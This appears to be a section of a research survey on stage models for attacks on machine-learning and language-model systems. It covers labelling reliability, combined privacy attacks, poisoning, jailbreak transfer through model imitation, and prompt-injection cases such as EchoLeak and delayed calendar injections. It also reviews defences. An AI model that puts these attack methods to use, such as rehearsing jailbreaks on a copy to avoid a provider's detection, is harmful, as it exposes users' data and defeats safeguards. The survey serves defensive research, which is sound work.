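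Another ATLAS record mixes real and imagined steps more thoroughly. A researcher set up fake company accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and employees joined them and uploaded private models. Later in the sequence, the researcher "could have searched" the victim's environment for models. A subsequent step, editing a model to contain false facts, really happened, but the model was Llama 2, which is publicly available. Someone reading the record as one sequence could conclude that the company's own model was tampered with. Noting the target of every action prevents this misreading.

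When an analyst codes one action twice, the mapping contains two steps that rest on the same evidence. In the PoisonGPT exercise, researchers altered a language model to give a false answer about the first moon landing and published it under a name close to the original's. In the ATLAS record, the last two steps are that users may lose trust in the application and that they may lose trust in the model's creators or in AI generally. Both describe one expected reaction, and the record has no separate evidence for either.

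Giving one action two labels can still be correct. When a researcher planted false memories in ChatGPT through a shared document, the document first delivered the instructions and later remained available to affect other users. ATLAS applies the same technique under both Initial Access and Persistence, once for each effect. The coder can keep both labels but should count the document as one action.

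A forced order is easiest to spot when a record presents alternatives as a sequence. In a demonstration called AIKatz, researchers stole login tokens from the desktop applications of AI assistants. The record ends with four things an attacker could do next: run up the victim's bill, read the victim's conversations, delete them, or get the victim banned by sending too many messages. It links each to the next, as if an attacker had to read the conversations before deleting them. All four should branch from the step where the attacker gains access to the assistant.

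The same record includes an invented step, Initial Access, which it lists first. According to the description, the attacker only needed access to the victim's computer, and nobody demonstrated how to get it. This requirement matters for judging the risk, since Anthropic closed the researchers' report on the grounds that the attack was local. A coder should record such a requirement as an assumption.

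Stage models encourage people to fill gaps, because an empty stage looks like an oversight. Nassi and colleagues record privilege escalation in 33 of their 36 attacks. For EchoLeak, they cite Copilot's automatic mixing of the attacker's email with other retrieved material. Copilot normally does this, which fits McHugh's reading of the attack as misuse of existing access. A warning sign is a step whose only evidence is that a later step took place. The inference is sometimes sound, as when an intruder's program on a computer implies that something delivered it, but the step then belongs in the record as inferred.

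### How well coders agree

Several research groups have measured how consistently people assign ATT&CK labels to reports about ordinary intrusions. Most use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most techniques are rare. If two coders each assigned a technique at random to 5% of sentences, they would agree on 90.5% of sentences, nearly always because neither had assigned it, but κ would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are conventionally called "substantial".

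For *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two researchers labelled nearly 2,000 sentences from the summaries of 83 incident reports. They left out sub-techniques to make the categories clearer. Their agreement averaged 0.68 over 114 techniques but fell below their own quality threshold of 0.7 for 49 of them, so coders often differ on many labels, which the average alone doesn't show.

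Training and written rules probably help. The annotators for *CTI2TTP* (2026) reached agreement of 0.76 before they discussed any disagreements. They had worked through practice examples, and their guidelines covered the most common sources of disagreement. For the *AnnoCTR* dataset (2024), by contrast, a single expert assigned all the ATT&CK labels. A second annotator checked nine documents with little time for training, and the paper acknowledges that the measured agreement is probably lower than people could reach.

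These figures mostly measure agreement on labels, but coders first have to agree on what to label. In an example from *CTI-HAL* (2025), two analysts coded the same report on a phishing campaign. One made 22 annotations and the other 19. They had only 11 in common and gave the same label to 8 of those. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was about 0.65, which again counts as substantial agreement. That score appears to cover only the items that both analysts marked. Between them they marked about 30 different items and fully agreed on 8, or 27%. Most of their disagreement arose when they split the report into actions, before they chose any technique, so the second coder should start from the raw evidence and not from the first coder's list.

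Analysts are not much more consistent when they check someone else's labels than when they code from scratch. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers reviewed existing codings of 25 reports, which included 147 ATT&CK labels, and rated each item on a three-point scale from supported to unsupported. They reached a weighted kappa of 0.67 on the ATT&CK labels and 0.62 on the relationships between items. Weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 0.68 for coding from scratch. Still, approving or rejecting a finished coding takes about as much personal judgement as writing one.

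All of these studies used ATT&CK. Agreement on ATLAS could well be lower, because some of its techniques, such as Extract AI Model and Train Proxy via Replication, differ only in the attacker's purpose.

### Automatic mapping

Language models can read a report and propose techniques in seconds. Several of the same studies collected human labels to test how well they do this, but disagreement between annotators limits what such a test can establish. *CTI2TTP* also compared its annotators' labels using F1, a score that combines the share of reference labels a coder finds with the share of the coder's own labels that match the reference. With one annotator's labels as the reference, the other scored 78.3% on one dataset and 81.2% on another, averaged over techniques. A model that scored about 80% against one person's labels would therefore agree with that person about as well as a trained colleague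 does. A much higher score might mean that the model had learned that person's labeling habits.

The labels used to test models can also be out of date. The 2026 test of open-source models used the 211 main techniques in version 17.1 of ATT&CK, so it can't show whether a model recognises the AI-related techniques that MITRE added in October 2026.

Some labelling mistakes matter more to a defender than others. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), which tests automatic mapping on campaigns covered by several reports, therefore also examines whether mistakes change the security advice. For each campaign, it derives one set of security measures from the techniques that people identified and another from those that a program predicted. If the two sets match, the program's errors made no difference to the advice. Linking techniques to measures requires further judgement, however. Of the 82 techniques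 in the evaluation, 38 had no confirmed link to any security measure, and two researchers who assessed possible links disagreed 26 times before a third decided.

Automation should work best where the answer is in the text, as when Damianakis and Psounis had a language model sort prompt injections by how they were constructed. A tactic is harder to label because it depends on the attacker's purpose, which may be missing from the report or only a guess. Sentence-by-sentence labels also don't show whether two sentences describe the same action, whether the action took place, or what it made possible. A model's proposed labels are more useful if it has to cite the passage behind each one, because a reviewer can then reject a step if the passage only describes what the attacker "could have" done. For the agreement check in the last step, the second coder should work without the model's draft,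 since otherwise both coders may repeat its mistakes.

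## Using stages to find out how attacks strengthen one another

In attack composition, an attacker uses one attack, the support attack, to strengthen another, the primary attack. The thief in the bank example copied the fraud detector to get a fraudulent payment past it, so extraction was the support attack and evasion was the primary attack. To find such pairs systematically, Liu and colleagues divided the primary attack into preparation, execution and evaluation, and asked at which phase a second attack could help.

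They studied four attacks on finished models: adversarial examples, membership inference, attribute inference and property inference. They attacked image classifiers with three common architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19). The training datasets were CelebA (photographs of faces), CIFAR10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and Places (indoor and outdoor scenes). The pictures also have a second property that the classifier isn't meant to predict, such as whether a CIFAR10 picture shows an animal.

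### Four pairs of attacks

Property inference can help an attacker prepare for attribute inference. To infer a hidden attribute of a picture, an attacker with white-box access feeds the model's internal representation of the picture to a small classifier, which they have trained on auxiliary pictures whose attribute they already know. If nearly all of these auxiliary pictures have the attribute, the classifier may learn to predict that every picture has it. Property inference estimates how common the attribute is in the target model's training data, and the attacker uses this estimate to choose a better-balanced set of auxiliary pictures.

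During execution, adversarial examples can give an attacker extra evidence of whether a picture was in the training data. The attacker changes the picture little by little until the model gives a different answer, then measures how far the altered picture is from the original. Pictures from the training data tend to need larger changes. Liu and colleagues add this distance to the evidence that membership inference ordinarily uses, such as the model's confidence in each possible answer.

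The same distances can help with property inference, which also happens during execution. The attacker trains many shadow models on data with different proportions of the property, then trains another classifier to predict the proportion from a model's outputs. Training shadow models takes a lot of computation, so extra information from each one is valuable.

In the evaluation phase, property inference can correct the results of membership inference. A picture is more likely to come from the training data if it has the property that most of the training data has, so the attacker raises or lowers its membership score accordingly. Applying the same correction to every picture would only move the threshold for calling a picture a member. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to set the size of the correction for each picture.

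The table shows the accuracy of each pair for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, their main example.

| Phase | Primary attack | Support attack | Primary attack alone | With support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Attribute inference | Property inference | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Execution | Membership inference (black-box, shadow model) | Adversarial examples | 0.664 | 0.851 |
| Execution | Property inference | Adversarial examples | 0.890 | 0.960 |
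| Evaluation | Membership inference (black-box, some training data known) | Property inference | 0.631 | 0.669 |

The experiments are packaged in a toolkit called CoAT, which has separate modules for preparing data and models, running single attacks, combining them and scoring the results. Other researchers can swap in a newer version of an attack or add another pair of attacks. In June 2025 the code was available only on request.

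### The largest gain repairs a failed attack

The jump from 0.500 to 0.894, which looks like the strongest result, started from an attack that didn't work at all. The unaided attack had evidently learned to give the same answer for every picture. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.667. If half the test pictures have the attribute, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is also 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

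This happened in three of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset, where the support attack raised accuracy by about 0.40. In the other six, the average gain was 0.04. On DenseNet121 with CIFAR10, for example, attribute inference alone already scored 0.911, and property inference raised this to 0.929.

Even the repair may not need property inference. The attacker must know the attribute of every auxiliary picture to train the classifier, so they can simply choose equal numbers with and without it. Liu and colleagues say they trained the target models on evenly split data for every attack except property inference, so an attacker who assumed an even split would have been right. The experiment needed a comparison with this simpler attacker. Without one, it shows that balanced data matters, but not that the attacker needs property inference to balance it.

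The baselines are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of unaided attribute inference twice, once with the results for the pair of attacks and once with those for a chain of three, and four of the nine figures differ. For VGG19 on Places, the unaided attack's accuracy is 0.910 in one set of results and 0.500 in the other, so the apparent benefit of adding support attacks there depends almost entirely on which baseline the reader uses.

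Chains of three attacks add little beyond what pairs achieve. In one chain, adversarial examples improve property inference, which then improves attribute inference. On ResNet18 with CIFAR10, the chain reaches an accuracy of 0.901, compared with 0.894 for the pair. Over all nine combinations, the chain beats the pair by an average of 0.004 but does worse in three. In a chain ending in membership inference, the result for VGG19 on Places rises from 0.630 with no support attack to 0.647 with one and 0.652 with two. Liu and colleagues explain that the confidence of property inference was already above 95%, so making it more accurate could do little to improve the final attack.

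### Membership inference at a strict threshold

Accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference. Someone who wants to show that a particular patient's record was in a medical dataset needs an attack that rarely flags a non-member, even if it misses many members. A stricter measure is the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

Despite the rise from 0.664 to 0.851, the combined attack is only slightly better by this measure, finding 0.6% of members where the unaided attack finds 0.4%. The extra distance helps separate the two groups on average, but the attacker can still confidently identify very few individuals.

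With white-box access, the share of members found on the same model rises from 0.3% to 87.9%. This could be a real advantage of white-box access, which lets the attacker calculate the smallest effective changes to a picture more precisely. But the combined attack finds an oddly consistent share of members, between 48.6% and 50.1%, in all six white-box tests on Places, which cover three architectures and two kinds of auxiliary data. In one of these tests it finds 49.0%. If members and non-members are equally common, that gives an accuracy of (0.490 + 0.999) / 2 = 0.745, close to the reported 0.743. The attack therefore seems to recognise half the members almost perfectly and to treat everything else as a non-member. Some quirk of the data or processing might mark those pictures, so someone should replicate the result before others build on it.

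On CelebA, the combined attack never finds more than 1.1% of members at this threshold with either kind of access, except when it uses LiRA, a stronger method that compares a model's output with those of many shadow models trained with and without the record. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on CelebA to how they built its classes from two facial features. Another possible explanation is that the CelebA models overfit less. Membership inference relies on models responding differently to their training data, and the CelebA models have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. For DenseNet121, the gap is 0.15 on CelebA, compared with about 0.20 on CIFAR10 and 0.22 on Places.

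LiRA's baseline differs widely between experiments. On ResNet18 with CIFAR10, LiRA without a support attack finds 12.0% of members in the experiments with adversarial examples but only 0.2% in those with property inference. This difference is larger than most of the gains from adding a support attack.

The evaluation also lacks a score for the distance to an adversarial example alone, which earlier researchers had used to infer membership. Without that score, nobody can tell how much of the 0.851 comes from combining two attacks and how much from replacing a weak signal with a better one.

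### Sampling error and a coarse correction

Liu and colleagues tested property inference on 100 models, so the rise in accuracy from 0.890 to 0.960 means 96 correct inferences instead of 89. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n models is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.031 for 0.890 and 0.020 for 0.960. If the two sets of 100 models were independent, the difference of 0.07 would have a standard error of 0.037 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.002 to 0.142. Testing both attacks on the same models would allow a more precise comparison, but this requires knowing how often each attack succeeded where the other failed.

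The full set of results is more convincing, because adversarial examples improved property inference in all nine combinations of architecture and dataset, by 0.08 on average. If improvements and declines were equally likely, all nine would be improvements only once in 512 times. The tests share datasets and methods, so they aren't fully independent, but adversarial examples probably do help property inference. Liu and colleagues estimate that on CIFAR10 they help at least as much as 300 extra shadow models would.

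The smallest gain comes from using property inference to correct membership scores. Suppose 80% of a model's training pictures show animals, while half of the non-members do. An attacker who calls every animal picture a member will be right about 80% of members and 50% of non-members, for an accuracy of 65%. The property helps, but the attacker would also flag half of all non-members and couldn't use it to distinguish one animal picture from another. This may be why the combined attack never finds more than 1.5% of members at the strict threshold.

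The correction also requires an uneven split in the training data. It is proportional to P − 0.5, where P is the share of the training data with the same property as the picture, so it is zero when the split is even. If the even split used for other attacks was also used here, the correction had no effect, and any improvement must have come from the extra network.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, a training method M satisfies it if, for every set O of possible results,

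Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. Developers usually achieve this by adding noise during training.

Liu and colleagues tested ResNet18 with ε set to 10, 20 and 50. These guarantees are weak. At ε = 10, one record may change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, although actual leakage can be much lower. Even so, the noise at ε = 10 cut the model's test accuracy on CIFAR10 from 0.677 to 0.327.

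Some pairs of attacks still gained, with adversarial examples improving black-box membership inference on CIFAR10 from 0.529 to 0.659. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record, including one that combines several signals, so a better attack can get closer to the limit but cannot exceed it. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as a way of bypassing differential privacy. It suggests instead that the guarantee allowed more leakage than the unaided attack revealed.

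Property inference is different, because the proportion of animals in a dataset isn't a fact about one record and differential privacy isn't designed to hide it. On CIFAR10 at ε = 10, the primary attack's accuracy fell from 0.890 to 0.610 when the attacker added the support attack's distances to adversarial examples. The loss is almost five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy fell in all six tests on CIFAR10 and Places and rose slightly in the three on CelebA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the outputs of the badly damaged CIFAR10 and Places models were too noisy for the distances to help.

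A real attacker could avoid much of this loss by trying the combination on shadow models first and dropping it if it didn't help. A defender shouldn't assume that an attacker with more attacks is always more dangerous.

### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Liu and colleagues leave out attacks on training, such as poisoning. They acknowledge that an attacker could act during both training and inference, but call this assumption "overly strong" because the attacker would need to interfere with training or own the training data. Other research suggests that a much weaker attacker is enough.

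*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who can add a few records to a training set once and later query the trained model. Adding 8 samples to CIFAR10, about 0.02% of the data, raised the attacker's chance of correctly identifying that a chosen picture was in the training set from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

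The attacker needs poison that makes the model's response to the target picture depend as much as possible on whether the original was in the training data. Adding copies of the picture would fail because the model would memorise them and recognise the picture either way.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that this can work perfectly against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. If the classifier uses three neighbours, the attacker adds three examples to the training data: a copy of the target with the correct label, a copy with a wrong label, and a slightly altered version with the same wrong label. If the original is also in the training data, it and the two copies are the nearest examples, and the correct label wins by two votes to one. If the original is absent, the altered version takes its place and the wrong label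 wins. A single query therefore reveals whether the target was in the training data. The attack on neural networks follows the same principle, but its results are less certain.

Poisoning made the later attack more accurate and also removed much of its need for shadow models, which reduces the computation required. Poisoning had the greatest effect on records that were originally hardest to identify.

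*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) answers more directly the objection that the attacker is unrealistic. Some developers adapt language models using conversations or questions contributed by the public. The attacker in this paper is an ordinary contributor who knows only the dataset's subject and later sees only the finished model's output. The attacker's poisoned contributions teach the model to offer questions on a given topic. The attacker then asks for many such questions, in the hope that some will be other people's contributions.

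With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000 genuine ones, the attacker recovered 8.84% of one model's training questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%, and 5.85% of another's, up from 1.90%. More than nine in ten questions were not recovered, and the training questions were about mathematics and coding rather than taken from private messages. Still, the poisoned examples were hard to detect, and the best filter tested had an F1 score of only 0.378.

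Furukawa and Oprea developed their poison on their own small model, used it to influence the victim's training, and carried out the extraction after deployment. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the poisoning is part of preparing the extraction attack. But unlike choosing auxiliary pictures, it changes the victim's model, and a defender could catch it before the extraction starts. To show this difference, a record of the composition needs to include the lifecycle stage as well as the attacker phase.

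The limit set by differential privacy applies to any training set, including a poisoned one, so it also covers these attacks. How much it protects against them depends on ε. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), for example, describes recovering a social security number from a language model trained with a standard form of differential privacy.

Poisoning can also work against membership inference. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that poisoned training data can make membership tests on language models perform much worse than random guessing. Poisoning can support or ruin the inference, depending on how the attacker designs the poison.

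### Poisoning that supports other attacks

Liu and colleagues say they are the first to study interactions between attacks systematically. However, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, had already studied adversarial inputs and poisoned models together. An attacker who changes only the input may have to alter it noticeably, and one who changes only the model may cause errors on other inputs. In simplified notation, Pang and colleagues' attacker chooses an input x and model parameters θ that minimise

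L(x, θ) + λF(x) + νS(θ)

L is small when the model gives the attacker's answer, F measures how visibly the input has changed, and S measures how much the model's behaviour has changed on other inputs. The weights λ and ν reflect how much the attacker cares about each side effect. The attack optimises the input and the model in turn, so each change builds on the other.

Pang and colleagues found that the two attacks reinforced each other and that combining them could evade defences built for either one. A scheme that requires one attack to support another would have to treat one of these as supporting the other, even though the attacker develops them together and neither is clearly primary.

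In other cases, it is clear which attack strengthens the other. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) describes poisoning the examples that teach a language model how to respond to instructions. This poisoning makes the model more vulnerable to the general structure of a prompt injection, whereas an ordinary backdoor needs a particular trigger. An attacker can therefore use many different injections later, and a defender has no fixed trigger to search for.

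Attackers can also combine ways of raising a victim's computing costs. Language models produce text in pieces called tokens, and each token takes computing time. *FragToken* (2026) trains a model to write the same text in more and smaller pieces, while other attacks make its answers longer. Under five existing attacks, a model trained this way produced 1.53 to 3.08 times as many tokens as one without the training.

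These multipliers don't mean that the attacks strengthen each other. The altered model produced 2.56 times as many tokens even for ordinary questions. If the two effects were independent, they would multiply, so an attack that produced 887 tokens alone would have produced about 2,270 with the altered model, but it produced 2,020. Another attack produced 777 tokens alone and would have produced about 1,990, but it produced only 1,257. Both combinations were worse for the victim than either attack alone, but the second attack contributed less than it would have by itself.

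### Extraction as a first step

Liu and colleagues also left out model extraction, arguing that it mostly turns black-box access into white-box access and so falls outside their definition of composition. But they accept that it can strengthen many other attacks, which sounds like a support attack, and their preparation phase includes training a model to imitate the target. Excluding extraction keeps their experiments manageable, but it leaves the best-known composition out of the study.

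Researchers have used extraction this way for years. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes how Papernot and colleagues used substitute models to attack image classifiers in 2017. It also reports that Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between two goals of extraction. A thief who wants a free copy of a service needs one that performs well on ordinary inputs, while an attacker preparing adversarial examples needs one that makes the same mistakes as the target on unusual inputs.

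Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether the same approach works for jailbreaks. They applied 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 language models with public weights. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer to another model if it worked strongly on the first and the two models represented ordinary text similarly.

They then made three pairs of models more similar by training one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. Similarity rose in every pair, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreaks that worked on the trained copy also became more effective against the model it had imitated, whether they were existing jailbreaks or new ones optimised on the copy.

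The attacker in this experiment never sends the target a harmful request while building the copy. A provider that looks only for harmful requests would see nothing suspicious until the attacker sent the finished attack.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that prompt injections optimised on smaller open models did not transfer to frontier models such as GPT-5. This is compatible with the result from Angell and colleagues, because they trained their copies on the target's answers and the largest model they imitated had 27 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether imitation would narrow the gap between a small model and a frontier one. Angell and colleagues' copies improved much less when the copy and the target belonged to the same family, which suggests that there is a limit to how similar a small model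 can become to a larger one.

### Combining attacks on language models

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple ways to rewrite a forbidden request. They applied the pairs to 520 requests and sent the results to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model. Testing every pair lets readers see how many fail, which they can't learn from a study that reports four successful pairs.

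They counted a pair as successful only if both changes were still recognisable in the final text and the pair worked more often than either change alone. Between 5% and 14% of pairs passed, depending on the model, and no pair passed on all three models. Many changes interfered with each other, and the order in which they were applied mattered. Some pairs looked effective only because one change was already strong. These pairs worked more often than the weaker change but less often than the stronger one.

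These combinations were deliberately simple, and the attacker didn't adapt to the model's answers. All three models were old by 2026. A persistent attacker could search for the few pairs that work on a given target. But the results are a better guide to what an arbitrary combination will do than a list of chosen successes.

Some reported gains from combining attacks aren't measurements at all. *AttackEval* (2026) calculates the success rate of a combined prompt injection from the rates of its parts, P_A and P_B:

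P_A + P_B − P_A × P_B + ε

Without its last term, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds. That would suit an attacker who sends two separate messages, but not one who puts both methods into the same message, where they can interfere with each other. The last term, which is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy, adds a "synergy bonus" of between 0.04 and 0.14. If each method works 30% of the time, the formula gives the combination a success rate of between 55% and 65%. Because the formula always gives a combination a higher success rate than either method alone, its results cannot be evidence that combining attacks helps.

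### Did the phases predict the useful pairs?

Four attacks can form 12 pairs of one supporting and one primary attack. If each pair could work at any of three phases, there are 36 possibilities. Liu and colleagues report on four of these and do not say which others they tried or expected to fail. For instance, their taxonomy has no rule for deciding that property inference should help attribute inference but membership inference shouldn't.

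Earlier discoveries inspired much of this work. Researchers already knew that members and non-members differ in their distance to an adversarial example, and using these distances for property inference extends that idea to whole datasets. *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues, 2022) had described an attack based on a related idea, measuring how much a model's output varies near its training samples. Zhou and colleagues had used property inference to improve membership inference on image generators, with a correction that Liu and colleagues adapted. Only the use of property inference to balance auxiliary data seems to have come from thinking about what an attacker needs during preparation.

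The phase labels are also debatable. An attacker who uses adversarial distances in membership inference measures them on auxiliary pictures while training the attack classifier, which is preparation, and then on the target picture, which is execution. The correction of membership scores is labelled evaluation, but the attacker has to train a network beforehand to set the size of the correction. The correction is also part of producing the answer, while evaluation elsewhere in the taxonomy means measuring how well an attack worked and learning from its errors. So the researchers mostly used the phases to classify pairs of attacks they already had reason to try.

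Stages can still be useful as a checklist. Asking what an attack needs beforehand, what else it could measure while running, and what could correct its results afterwards may suggest pairs of attacks that nobody has tested. Predicting that one attack will help another requires some explanation of why it would.

In *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) offer such an account for a related problem, which is that a defence against one attack can make a model more vulnerable to another. For example, training a model to resist adversarial examples can make membership inference easier. They proposed that overfitting and memorisation cause many of these interactions, used this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and confirmed both by experiment. Two confirmed predictions are limited evidence, but the experiments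 could have refuted them. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing interactions between defences and attacks, makes it easier to check more such predictions.

Dividing attacks into parts by function can also help predict which combinations will work well. *MT-JailBench* (2026) measured the effects of different components of jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. How an attack writes its messages and how it decides what to do next accounted for most of the differences in performance. *MT-JailBench* then combined the best version of each of these two components, taken from two existing attacks. The new attack had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 models.

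Researchers could test attacker phases in a similar way. They would write down which of the 36 possibilities they expect to work and why, run all of them, and publish the failures. Each pair would have to beat a well-prepared primary attack and, where the support attack can achieve the goal alone, the support attack as well. CoAT already contains the four attacks, so most of the remaining work would be building the missing combinations.

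## Using stages to plan defences and tests

Defenders like stage models mainly because, in these models, blocking any one stage defeats the whole attack. Hutchins and colleagues built their kill chain around this idea and argued that it leaves attackers with no built-in advantage. They also urged defenders to catch intruders at earlier stages. Both the argument and the advice depend heavily on assumptions that often fail for attacks on machine learning.

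### The arithmetic of breaking one link

Let p_i be the probability that the defences block stage i. If the attacker needs every stage and the blocks are independent of one another, an attack with n stages succeeds with probability

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Several weak defences can therefore combine into a fairly good one. The table starts with four stages, each with defences that block 30% of attempts, and then drops one assumption at a time.

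| Case | Calculation | Chance that the attack succeeds | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs all four stages and has one try | 0.7⁴ | 24% | None |
| All four defences fail together or not at all | 0.7 | 70% | The blocks are independent |
| The attacker can skip two stages | 0.7² | 49% | Every stage is necessary |
| The attacker has ten independent tries | 1 − (1 − 0.24)¹⁰ | 94% | The attacker tries only once |

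Defences fail together when they share a weakness. Suppose checks at four different stages all rely on the same language model to recognise malicious text. Wording that fools the model once will probably fool it every time, so the four checks may protect little better than one. Against most real sets of defences, an attacker's chance of success is presumably between 24% and 70%.

Attackers on language models often skip stages, as in EchoLeak, which worked without a jailbreak.

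Hutchins and colleagues see repeated attempts as an opportunity for the defender, because attackers reuse tools and servers to save money, so each failed attempt can reveal something that helps to block the next. They illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December, the defenders discovered a previously unknown exploit while blocking the delivery. In March, the attackers got round those defences with a new delivery method but reused the exploit, and another defence stopped them. By June, the defenders had countermeasures at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

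Learning of this kind can make an attacker much less likely to succeed. If each failure lets the defenders halve the attacker's chance on the next try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 41% instead of 94%. But the defenders have to notice the failures, and changing approach has to be slow or difficult for the attacker. Defenders learn little of use from a failed prompt injection if the attacker can reword it in a minute.

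The formula also treats early and late stages alike. Doubling the block rate at any one of the four stages, to 60%, lowers the attacker's chance of success to 14%. One good reason to stop attacks early, which the formula leaves out, is that some attacks do harm before they finish. For example, a worm may already have spread to other users by the time a defence at the final stage stops it from leaking data.

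Cost could be another reason to defend early, if early defences are cheaper. Hutchins and colleagues argue that defenders who reconstruct a whole intrusion can force the attacker to change every stage next time, which is expensive for the attacker. That argument doesn't establish whether an early defence costs the defender less to run than a late one.

### Rehearsals that the defender can't see

MITRE acknowledges that attackers can do some AI Attack Staging offline, out of the defender's reach. The *Create Proxy AI Model* entry in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, lists none of the "artifacts" that the catalogue uses to connect attacks with defences, although this may only mean that nobody has added them yet.

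A defender blocks almost no attempts at a stage they can't see. The block rate at later stages also falls, because the attacker can use the unseen stage to discard attempts that would have failed.

Suppose the bank's fraud detector would block 90% of the payments the thief is considering. The thief's copy matches the detector's decision on 80% of the payments the detector would accept and 80% of those it would block. Out of 1,000 payments, the detector would accept 100, and the copy accepts 80 of these. The copy also wrongly accepts 180 of the other 900. If the thief submits only payments that the copy accepts, 80 out of 260 get through, or 31% instead of 10%. With a copy that matches 95% of the decisions in each group, the figure is 68%.

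The bank would have overestimated its protection if it had measured the block rate with unrehearsed attacks, so its tests should include attackers who first practise on a copy of its model. The attacker needs the bank's answers only while making that copy, and the bank can make the copy worse by limiting queries or returning less detail.

An attacker can practise on a commercial AI assistant using their own account, as the researchers did in the Copilot demonstration. These early stages may be visible only to the company that runs the assistant, and the later ones mainly to the victim's organisation. The argument that a defender can stop an attack by breaking any one link treats the two as a single party.

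### Defences against each promptware stage

In the revised version of *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues review 21 classes of defence against promptware and rate each on how much it reduces usability, how much effort it takes to deploy and how much effort it takes to maintain. The table places each class under the stage for which they mainly discuss it, with one example per stage.

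| Stage | Classes | Example | Rated cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | Use separate models for the user's instructions and for untrusted text | High for usability and deployment, medium for maintenance |
| Privilege escalation | 5 | Mark which parts of the input are instructions and which are data | Low throughout |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | – | – |
| Persistence | 4 | Ask the user before saving anything to long-term memory | Medium for usability and deployment, low for maintenance |
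| Command and control | 0 | – | – |
| Lateral movement | 3 | Compare outputs with inputs to catch text that copies itself | Low, but high for maintenance |
| Actions on objective | 6 | Run the agent's commands in an isolated environment | High for usability and deployment, low for maintenance |

These ratings don't suggest that early defences are less burdensome. Three classes of defence have a low burden on all three measures, except for one variant that requires training the model. Two of them counter privilege escalation. One marks the input, and the other alters it at random so that a carefully worded jailbreak stops working. The third acts at the last stage by planting canary tokens, unique markers in sensitive data that reveal when the data leaks. The most thorough defence against initial access is among the most burdensome, but so is isolating the agent's commands at the last stage.

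How much a defence reduces usability depends more on how strong a guarantee it offers than on the stage it targets. Brodt and colleagues conclude that every defence that fully prevents an attack significantly reduces usability. Their own ratings make policy rules a partial exception, because the effect of these rules on usability ranges from low to high depending on how strict they are. The defences that affect usability least either make an attack less likely to work or, like canary tokens, report a leak after the attacker has reached the data.

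The review doesn't provide block rates, so a defender can't put its ratings into the formula. Block rates would also go out of date as attackers adapt. One defence against initial access makes an agent decide its whole plan from the user's request before it reads untrusted text, so that injected instructions can't add actions. Attackers responded with instructions that wait for a later message from the user, as in the calendar attack that waited for a "thank you".

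The empty rows for reconnaissance and command and control are smaller gaps than they appear. An attacker can skip reconnaissance, and limiting which tools an agent can use leaves less for the attacker to find, although the review lists that measure under lateral movement. Three of the defences listed for other stages also help against command and control. That stage requires both persistence and an application that fetches untrusted content from the internet, so removing either one prevents it.

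Removing a necessary condition also prevents a common kind of data theft. Brodt and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison, who observed that stealing data through a language-model application requires three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. A developer who removes any one of them prevents the theft, whichever stages the attacker goes through. Planning around these conditions is safer than counting stages because the theft can't happen without all three. It doesn't cover every harm, since the Copilot attack that gave an employee false bank details needed no outgoing channel.

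### Looking for techniques that many attacks share

If attackers can choose between several routes, defenders can save effort by concentrating on a step that the routes share. Suppose two four-step routes share one step, and defences block each step 30% of the time. An attacker who tries both routes succeeds 40% of the time. Raising the block rate to 60% lowers the attacker's success rate to 23% if done at the shared step, but only to 33% if done at a step on just one route.

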